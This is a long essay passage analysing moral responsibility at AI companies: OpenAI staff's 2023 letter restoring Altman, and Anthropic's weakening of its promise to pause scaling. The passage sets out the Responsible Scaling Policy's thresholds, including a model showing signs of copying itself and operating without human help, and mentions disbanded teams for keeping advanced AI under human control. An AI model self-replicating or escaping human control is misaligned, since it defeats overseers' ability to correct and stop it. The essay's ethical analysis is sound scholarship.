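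Several signatories have given other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety than OpenAI did. Sutskever testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati thought Altman had at times deceived her, but wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

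This reasoning is partly circular. OpenAI was at risk of collapse largely because its employees were threatening to leave. Each employee could treat the others' departure as a fact she had to respond to, but together they were creating the danger. If the same 747 people had promised to stay until the board explained itself, much of the danger would have passed. Some danger would have remained, because Altman, Brockman and a few senior researchers had already gone and investors might have withheld money.

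Most signatories also knew very little about why the board had acted. The directors had published no examples of Altman's conduct, and even Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Toner acknowledged, in testimony covered by Lopatto, that they had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side. Sutskever has since said that the process was rushed and that he relied on second-hand information without checking it. Meanwhile, according to McCauley's testimony, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

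The staff's ignorance partly excuses them. It would excuse them more if they had asked only for an explanation or an independent inquiry. Instead they demanded that the directors resign and Altman return, which settled a dispute whose facts they did not know. Sutskever and Murati cannot plead ignorance in the same way, since they had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. They have to plead necessity, the claim that losing the company would have been worse than restoring a man they distrusted.

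Whether OpenAI's destruction would have been worse depends on what the mission was. During the crisis, executives told the directors that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner answered that it would be consistent. The signatories cited her view as evidence against the board. Her answer was blunt, given that she was speaking to people about to lose their jobs, but it fits OpenAI's Charter, which allows the mission to succeed through somebody else's work. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but did not think the crisis was one of them. At trial he argued that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). If so, the mission is presumably larger than the company too, and the company's survival must be justified separately.

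### Did the staff cause drift?

The staff's threat seems to have changed the outcome. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", gave Altman more leverage, and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). On this account, neither Microsoft nor the staff could easily have prevailed alone, because Microsoft needed employees who were willing to join it and they needed somewhere to go.

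Removing the directors made further drift easier. Future directors now had reason to think that if they dismissed a chief executive whom the staff supported, he could return and they could lose their own seats. Nadella testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" as replacements because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the team responsible for keeping very advanced AI under human control.

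Not all of this can be blamed on the letter. The board had dismissed Altman because it doubted his honesty and thought he resisted oversight, not because he sold products, and nobody knows what another chief executive would have done. The directors had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which might have gone well or badly. OpenAI had been moving towards commerce since at least 2019, so its employees did not begin the drift. They did, however, remove people who had the authority to resist it.

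Some of the consequences were also foreseeable. On 22 November Fortune (2023) wrote that "the money won" and predicted that the episode would take OpenAI "further away from its safety-first roots". A signatory who shared this view at the time could not later claim to be surprised by the change.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought it better to ask what each official contributed to a decision, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He objected to automatically blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little to do with the decision. He also objected to blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the person who designed a policy like the person who typed it up.

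Many people contributed to the outcome of the crisis at OpenAI. The directors fired Altman without preparing anyone, Altman and Brockman rallied support, and Nadella offered them and their colleagues jobs at Microsoft. Each employee who signed the letter against the board added one name. An employee might accept that the letter defeated the board but point out that her own signature made no difference.

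She would probably be right. Suppose the directors would have held out against any letter with fewer than 500 names. The letter had 747, so as many as 247 people could have withheld their signatures without changing the result. If 248 had done so, the board would not have given in. Each signatory can therefore truthfully claim that their own signature made no difference, even though the signatures together decided the outcome. If that claim cleared each of them, nobody would be responsible for the outcome.

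The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither gunman did anything wrong. Parfit argues that people make this mistake because they look only at the effects of a single act. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To identify who is in the set, Parfit looks for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently.

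In the example, 248 signatories were surplus, but they could be any 248, so no one can show that she was one of them. Someone who signed late on Monday, with hundreds of names already on the letter, has a better case that her signature was unnecessary than someone who signed first. Even so, she did not know how many signatures it would take to make the board give in, and a letter from nearly everyone was more frightening than one from two-thirds of the staff. The early signatures also encouraged others to sign, an effect that the count leaves out.

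Christopher Kutz, an American philosopher of law, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Complicity* (2000). His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the firestorm would have been much the same if any one of them had stayed home. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable for the destruction, however small his contribution, because he intentionally joined a shared plan to bring it about.

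The OpenAI letter fits this account well, because the plan was in writing. Anyone who signed took part in an attempt to remove the board and restore Altman, whether she did it for her shares, out of loyalty or, like Campbell, from fear of something worse. Her motive does affect how much blame she deserves. Kutz's approach also limits her responsibility, because the plan did not include disbanding safety teams or lifting the cap on investors' profits. If she bears any responsibility for those later steps, it is because she helped make them possible and should have foreseen them.

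Neither philosopher's argument shows that signing was wrong. If Altman's return saved OpenAI from something worse, then by the same reasoning all 747 signatories share the credit. But the arguments do rule out taking pride in the letter as a collective achievement while denying responsibility for one's own signature.

### Employees who were deceived

Some former employees see themselves as victims of OpenAI's drift. In April 2025 twelve people who had worked there between 2018 and 2024 tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Their lawyer, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote that ending the nonprofit's control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" (NBC San Diego). According to The Decoder, some staff had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical.

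Todor Markov, a former researcher, went further in a declaration attached to the brief, concluding that Altman had "directly lied to employees" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Altman had denied knowing that departing employees had to sign non-criticism agreements to keep shares they had already earned, but documents with his signature later became public. Markov came to see the Charter as "a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", which placed no real check on the company.

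No court has tested these claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor. His evidence about the exit agreements is stronger than his conclusion about the Charter, since someone who lies about one thing may be sincere about another. At trial Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

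A further difficulty with the word "smokescreen" is that the nonprofit board did try to check Altman in November 2023, and failed partly because employees would not accept its decision. Those who signed the letter helped to make OpenAI's safeguards as weak as Markov believed them to be. The brief names a Rosemary Campbell among the former employees, apparently the Rosie Campbell who signed the letter. Her two positions could be consistent, since she could have thought in 2023 that Microsoft was the greater danger and in 2025 that the nonprofit's control was still worth saving.

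A deceived recruit can be less responsible for helping a company that has abandoned its promise. Suppose Ben takes a job at Ana's bakery, for less than he could earn elsewhere, because she advertises that she gives bread to a shelter. Ana has secretly stopped giving it. Ben helps her profit from a false promise, but he isn't to blame if he believed her and had no good reason to check. He would have the same excuse if Ana had been honestly mistaken. But because she deceived him, she is responsible for his part as well as her own.

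The deception must also concern whatever the recruit needs an excuse for. Anyone who joined OpenAI in 2022 could have read about its for-profit arm and its ties to Microsoft, so she could hardly claim she thought it was an ordinary charity. But if she took the job because the nonprofit was in control, and OpenAI's leaders were hiding a plan to end that control, she would have an excuse for joining. A lie about exit agreements does nothing to excuse signing the 2023 letter, but evidence that Altman or Brockman misled her that weekend about why the board had acted might help.

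Once an employee finds out, her excuse covers only what she has already done. If Ben looks in the delivery book in March and is still selling bread under the sign in June, without having challenged Ana, he is responsible for his part in those months. He is entitled to some time to check the facts, object and look for other work, and he may have a good reason to stay if he is really trying to get the deliveries restarted. An employer who threatens to take back earned shares makes it harder to leave and speak out, so an employee who stays silent under that threat is less blameworthy than one who could speak out without losing anything.

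### Responsible employees and irresponsible companies

Some writers on AI safety argue that a company can behave recklessly even if everyone in it is conscientious. They imagine a firm that must either release a system with some chance of destroying the world or lose revenue by waiting. If the firm cares only about money, it may prefer the release, because its owners can lose no more money in a catastrophe than in a bankruptcy. Every employee wants to wait, but the firm may release the system anyway.

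One reason is that a firm may recruit people who don't believe in the danger, or who believe in it but are unlikely to speak up. Another is that the people who understand the risk may work in a separate team, while those who build and sell the product hear little about it. A third is that staff fail to coordinate. Anyone who refuses alone can expect the firm to replace her, although it could not replace everybody. Ordinary habits of hiring and management may be enough to produce all this without a plot. The argument is meant to show that such a company is possible, not that any existing company works this way.

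An OpenAI employee who responded to the argument partly agreed with it. He wrote that selective hiring is "very real", but that much of it happens because people who worry about human extinction refuse to apply. Those who do join often find the work stressful and leave, usually because they feel sidelined. He knew of only one colleague whom OpenAI had arguably dismissed for acting on such fears, and he thought the circumstances were complicated. He also saw no taboo on discussing the danger. Most people treat their work as just a job, and a company that doubles in size every year cannot keep everyone committed to the same beliefs.

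His account makes the company sound less sinister, but it doesn't clear the staff of responsibility. If OpenAI drifts because most employees have no strong view about where their work is leading, then they are not all conscientious, contrary to the premise of the original argument. Some may be to blame for their ignorance because they didn't ask. Managers who know that safety researchers leave because they feel sidelined can also change how they treat those researchers.

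The staff letter weakens the excuse that employees could not coordinate. Within a day, 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees had agreed on a demand and backed it with a credible threat to leave. The conditions were unusually favourable, since senior executives signed, a rich company was offering jobs, and many employees stood to gain if the demand succeeded. A letter demanding slower releases would have had none of these advantages. But after November 2023 OpenAI's employees could no longer claim to be powerless when they acted together, and they made no comparable threat when the company disbanded its safety teams the following year.

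## Anthropic's founders and the promise to pause: would someone worse do it anyway?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI almost three years before its staff signed that letter. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been a vice president of research at OpenAI. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. They founded a company that builds the same kind of system, and they have had to explain ever since why people who fear a technology should build it.

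### The case for building what you fear

Amodei assumes that many companies and governments will be able to build powerful AI, whatever Anthropic does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building powerful AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If so, it matters a great deal who the developers are.

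A careful company at the frontier, with some of the most capable models, could study dangers that appear only in large models. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety methods cannot be tried on small models. The company could also adopt strict safeguards and shame its competitors into matching them, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Governments might listen to its warnings because it had built the systems it was warning about.

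Some evidence suggests that the founders meant this. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Some evidence also suggests that the strategy worked. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such policies. It concedes that the US federal government has done little.

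Some of this influence may not have required a frontier company. The idea for Anthropic's safety policy came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests other organisations' models. The British government also asked leading companies for similar policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But the nonprofit's proposal might have had no effect if no leading company had been willing to adopt it first. Anthropic also hasn't always used its influence to make rules stricter. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to amend a proposed safety law to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.

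Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The argument needs Anthropic to behave differently from its competitors when doing so is expensive, and Anthropic cannot just assert that it will. Its promise to pause was its clearest commitment to behaving differently.

### The promise of 2023

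In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A model reached level three if it would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, such as with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

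Anthropic would test a model each time the model's effective computing power grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still somewhat below the dangerous level. If a test gave that warning and the safeguards for that level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

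In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that it would not count the effects of other companies' language models as part of the background, because that could start a "race to the bottom". It added that the danger from those models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic did allow for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Even then, it would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, described the company as "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps its most notable feature.

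### How the promise changed

The first revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the pause. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would not train another as capable until its security was strong enough. But a new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it would admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate them.

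In 2024, Anthropic also dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could pause. It promised instead to rehearse a pause and to warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen. It did not include this change in its list of notable ones.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it first put its level-three safeguards into effect, it narrowed the level-three security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. That may be true, but relaxing a standard just as it starts to apply invites suspicion.

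On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the industry list, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If it is clearly ahead with such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. It does not promise to wait if a careless competitor is level with it or ahead, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

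In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The reports and goals make it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

In April 2026, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. This expresses an attitude, and Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

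### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

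Other reasons concerned the policy itself. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models came out before longer studies could be finished. Some of the highest safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strongest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

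These practical difficulties are not reasons to drop the promise. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet its own standards, so discovering that it might not meet them meant that it might have to pause. Uncertain tests are a reason to stop earlier or to write better tests. Only the argument from competition gives Anthropic a reason to carry on without the safeguards it once thought necessary.

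Anthropic deserves credit for its candour here. It could have kept the old wording and quietly defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would never fail them. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

A week before the revision, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." Amodei added that Anthropic was trying to "keep this 10x revenue curve going". He had said before that if the company stayed on the sidelines, it would "lose and stop existing".

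A company can survive without growing tenfold every year. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so it was not about to close. It had enormous computing bills and no profits yet, and investors might have invested less in a company that had stopped growing. But in 2023 Anthropic had promised to arrange its finances with a pause in mind. If it could not afford one by 2026, its leaders could have foreseen the problem and had some power to avoid it. Tracing responsibility back to their earlier choices therefore makes them partly responsible for the pressure they were under.

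### Does a promise lapse when rivals do not reciprocate?

Suppose a baker, Ana, promises the families who live above her shop that she will shut the oven whenever its smoke filter breaks. The supermarket across the road also bakes bread, in an oven with no filter. Ana's filter breaks, and a replacement will take three weeks to arrive. If she shuts the oven, her customers will buy from the supermarket, which will bake more, and the street will be smokier than if she had kept baking.

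If Ana had told the families that she would shut the oven only if the supermarket fitted a filter too, she would owe them nothing now, because the condition would have been part of the promise. Anthropic's 2023 promise was conditional, but on the state of its own models and safeguards. Competitors mattered only under the emergency exception, and an ordinary commercial race is very different from a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

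From October 2024, the new footnote made the promise depend on competitors. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2025 therefore has a weaker complaint than someone who joined in 2023, but not a negligible one. The summary at the front of the 2024 document described "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and did not mention the exception. Anthropic also did not wait for the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue. In February 2026 it wrote that this had "not yet arisen", but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

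Alternatively, the families could release Ana from her promise. They might well do so if she explained about the supermarket, but she would have to ask them, and her business partner could not agree on their behalf. Amodei and Anthropic's board approved the 2026 revision unanimously, and the policy required them to consult the trust that elects most of the board. All of these people are on the side that made the promise. Anthropic had called it a public commitment, but nobody asked the public, or any government acting for it, to release the company.

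Finally, Ana might put up a new notice and point out that the old one had "subject to change" at the bottom. Anthropic's policy had a similar caveat. From the start, the company called it a framework that would "evolve over time" and set out a procedure for changing it, which the company followed. But in 2023 Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or different tests. Readers would therefore have expected it to change how it decided when to pause, but they had less reason to expect it to give up the duty to pause.

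If Anthropic could drop the pause whenever it became inconvenient, the promise also had very little content, and it was misleading to call it a commitment. Otherwise, Anthropic went back on its word in 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, treats the original as a commitment to pause, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

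Perhaps the fairest reading is that a company that publishes a policy, tells people to rely on it and warns that it may change has promised to keep to it unless it has a good reason to change, and to give that reason openly. Anthropic gave its reason openly. Whether the reason was good enough depends on how far the promise was conditional on other companies doing the same.

When two parties make a deal, one side's breach often frees the other. If Ana and the supermarket had agreed to fit filters and the supermarket had not, Ana could reasonably say the deal was off. But she made her promise to the families, and they have not let her down. Anthropic had no agreement with OpenAI or Google, and presented its willingness to act alone as a virtue. Its competitors had also reciprocated to some extent by adopting similar policies.

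Ana's better argument is that keeping her promise would hurt the people it was meant to protect. This might justify breaking the promise, though it would not make the promise lapse. Anthropic similarly argues that a solitary pause could leave the world less safe. That argument succeeds only if the claim is true and the change is no larger than the problem requires. The 2024 footnote already covered the case of a reckless competitor reaching a dangerous threshold. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and relied on that exception if the time came. It would have had to show that the exception applied, which is harder than not having made the promise, but that difficulty was part of the promise's value.

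### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The claim that a pause would make the world less safe is a form of the replaceability argument, and so is the founders' case for starting Anthropic. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. She thinks the research should not happen, but someone else will do it if she refuses. One of Anthropic's early investors has defended his stake in much the same way. He argues that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and he spends his returns on AI safety.

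The scientist argues only that her refusal would achieve nothing. Anthropic's founders need the stronger claim that their participation makes a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose a catastrophe is 10 per cent likely if a careful company leads the field, and 20 per cent likely if a careless one does. Without a new careful company, there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader will be careful, so the total risk is 17 per cent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20). If the founders join the race, that chance rises to 40 per cent, and the total risk falls by one percentage point, to 16 per cent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20).

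However, a new competitor also pushes the others in the race to move faster, which leaves everyone less time to work out how to make the systems safe. If this adds more than one point to the risk, the founders have made things worse by joining, even though they are more careful than anyone else and have made a careful leader more likely.

The one point is the extra chance of a careful leader (10 per cent) multiplied by the difference a careful leader makes (10 points). Changing either figure changes how much acceleration the founders can justify. The table keeps the extra chance fixed at 10 per cent and varies what else the new company does.

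| Invented assumption | Risk if they stay out | Risk if they join, before counting the faster race | Extra risk from racing that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful leader halves the risk from 20% to 10% | 17% | 16% | 1 point |
| As above, and careless companies copy some of the newcomer's safeguards, which cuts their risk to 19% | 17% | 15.4% | 1.6 points |
| Competition makes careful companies less careful, so a careful leader cuts the risk only to 18% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 0.2 points |

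The second row, the race to the top, shows why Anthropic's influence on other companies matters so much to its defence. The third row shows why the promise to pause matters. As with OpenAI, every safeguard the company gives up to keep pace makes its lead less valuable. If Anthropic would pause only when it was clearly ahead or when everyone else was already careful, its leadership would still have some value, but less than if it would pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. An argument from replaceability can therefore weaken over time. The founders may have been right to enter the race in 2021 and may have less reason to stay in it after several rounds of concessions.

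Nobody knows the real numbers, so Anthropic's founders had to estimate them, which meant judging the value of their own company. People tend to overrate their own carefulness and underrate that of competitors, particularly those they have recently fallen out with. OpenAI and Anthropic were each supposed to make the race to build advanced AI safer, but each also added a competitor. Altman told Musk in 2015 that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first, and six years later Anthropic's founders thought that someone other than OpenAI should.

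Each company could also say that its own effect on the speed of the race was tiny. In an example from Glover, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each takes one villager's bowl of beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss any one bandit causes, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a share of the total harm. A company that brings dangerous AI forward by a few weeks should include those weeks in the calculation, even if nobody else could detect them.

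Some people would reject the whole calculation. Glover discusses the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's remark that a decent person should resolve that lies may rule the world, but not through him. On this view, a person who builds something that may kill thousands is answerable for building it, whatever others would have done. This is persuasive when the act is plainly wrong in itself, like torturing a prisoner because a crueller guard would otherwise do it. It is harder to apply to training an AI model, which is mostly useful and only possibly disastrous. But even if joining the race lowers the total risk, Anthropic imposes part of the remaining risk on people who never agreed to it. It owes them more care than a bystander does, whether or not another company is worse.

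### Did the founders help to start the race?

Critics also object that Anthropic's founders helped to create the race they say they had to join. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Tom Brown, another founder, was first author on the paper that introduced GPT-3. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders also co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020. It showed that such models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power, so anyone with enough money could use it as a guide to building better ones.

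The founders' defenders answer that somebody else would have made these discoveries soon. Google researchers had invented the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017, and Google had far more computing power than OpenAI. Critics reply that Google was slow to use the transformer, and estimate that without OpenAI a product like ChatGPT would have arrived several years later. Google had trained very large language models before ChatGPT appeared but did not rush to sell them to the public. Others would therefore probably have made the discoveries anyway, but perhaps without the commercial panic that followed ChatGPT.

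Another reply is that the work had a safety purpose. Amodei wanted capable language models partly to test ways of training AI on human judgements, and he expected OpenAI to hold the models back while researchers made them safe. Instead, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 within months. Amodei may have been misled about its plans, which would reduce his blame for the release. But publishing the method did not depend on anyone else's plans, and the authors could foresee that other laboratories would read it.

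Some researchers also argued that scaling early was safer than scaling late. If developers held back while chips kept getting cheaper, someone might eventually use all the spare computing power at once, and AI would improve in a sudden leap that nobody was ready for. But the early success of OpenAI and its competitors also attracted investment in chips and gave manufacturers a reason to make many more, so the stock of computing power was not fixed.

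The reply that progress was inevitable is also in tension with the case for Anthropic. If the founders were so replaceable in 2019 that their work on GPT-2 changed nothing, it is hard to see why the world needed them to start a company in 2021. They could reply, with some truth, that others would soon have made the same technical discoveries but few would have been as careful. But putting a careful company at the frontier takes exceptional engineers, who also speed up progress. If the founders count their talent when they estimate the good they do, they also have to count it when they estimate how much they accelerate AI.

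The founders' conduct since leaving OpenAI is mixed evidence. Some early investors came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors'. Anthropic employees have since said this was the strategy at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed competitors' models, and it has helped set the pace of AI development since.

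None of this shows that founding Anthropic was wrong. People who helped cause a danger have, if anything, a stronger duty than others to reduce it. But the founders cannot describe their choice as a response to a race they had no part in creating.

### Founder control and the public offering

In 2026 Anthropic's founders came under a new source of pressure and also gained unusual protection from it. On 19 November the company sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The Associated Press reported that this was the largest initial public offering on record, at about $81 billion. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

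Leaders of listed companies often say that their shareholders would not tolerate a costly act of principle. Anthropic's founders protected themselves against that pressure, which causes amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's model. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing, a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a company they own. They lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

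Public shareholders therefore cannot replace most of the directors, outvote the founders or sell the company without the founders' consent. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally allowed to put safety before profit. If Anthropic weakens a safeguard from now on, its founders cannot say that the shareholders forced them to. They also cannot blame public shareholders for the revision of February 2026, which came nine months before the company had any.

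Anthropic's founders do face outside pressures. The company needs more capital for computing power than it can earn, and investors who cannot outvote the founders can still refuse to buy new shares. Employees and suppliers can also withhold what the company needs, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. But the founders chose how fast to grow, how to pay their staff and when to sell shares, and they kept the authority to choose differently.

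Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her equity, and can do so without losing the founders' joint vote. The pledge is some evidence that they are not in it for the money, but they still have an interest in the share price. A hypothetical founder with 1 per cent of the company would have held $17.5 billion of stock after the first day, and would keep $3.5 billion after giving the other $14 billion to charity. A founder who cares about those charities has a generous reason, as well as a selfish one, to want the price to rise. The generous reason can also distort the founder's judgement, and is harder to notice.

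Eleven days after the offering, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose. The company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

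One day's trading is weak evidence against the assumption that investors will always punish restraint, since they may have been reacting to something else or may have expected the pause to be short. The pause also shows that Anthropic could stop releasing models while it had competitors, which makes it harder to argue that it could never have promised to do so. Holding back a release is easier than halting training, though, because the company can keep building new models and selling its existing ones. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. It had paused without restoring its promise to pause, and it can start releasing again whenever it judges the time is right.

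## Anthropic and Gulf investment: what realism about business changes in judging a leader

On 20 July 2025, seven months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Dario Amodei told his staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* (2025) quotes much of the message. Critics often say that AI companies pursue money whatever their leaders profess. Amodei used a similar argument about his own company to persuade his employees to accept the decision.

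### The memo

Amodei had given people grounds to expect him to refuse Gulf investment. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he had argued that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". He had opposed large AI data centres in the Middle East and the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, because he thought authoritarian governments could use AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Anthropic had accepted money from entities associated with Gulf states before, but had ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds. Anthropic's leaders also stayed away in May 2025, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Nvidia joined President Trump in meeting the Saudi crown prince.

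Two months later Amodei wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Competitors were already taking Gulf money. MGX, an Emirati state investment firm, was backing Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. OpenAI also planned to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

Amodei wanted Anthropic to seek only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" and ruled out building data centres in the region. Anthropic also hoped to sell its services there, which he thought would be purely beneficial if the company enforced its usage rules. But he thought investors who might fund later rounds would have "soft power" over Anthropic, and that the largest sums might come only with further concessions. He proposed to "see how much we can get without agreeing to these things" and to refuse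 if the investors asked for more.

In a section headed "Erosion of Standards", he explained that he had wanted a ban on Gulf data centres because, without "a central authority blocking them", companies would gain an advantage by making ever closer deals with Gulf governments. Nobody had imposed the ban, and most competitors now seemed happy to train their largest models there. He argued that Anthropic had to make up some of the lost ground in a less objectionable way, though he wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

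Anthropic has taken money from Gulf investors. In September 2025 it named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in a $13 billion funding round, and in February 2026 MGX helped lead its $30 billion round.

Amodei had predicted that outsiders would accuse him of hypocrisy, and described them as "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* made the accusation within days and presented the memo as a sign that even companies that had built their reputations on ethics were abandoning ethics for funding. A spokesman told WIRED that Anthropic still believed the supply chain for advanced AI should be on American soil.

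### Was it hypocrisy?

Amodei's defence was that someone can consistently want a rule that stops everyone from doing something, and still "reluctantly" do it if the rule fails and everyone else does it. This is often right. A rich woman who thinks the rich should pay more tax isn't being hypocritical if she doesn't send the government a voluntary cheque, because her cheque alone would pay for very little and she never claimed that keeping her money wronged anyone.

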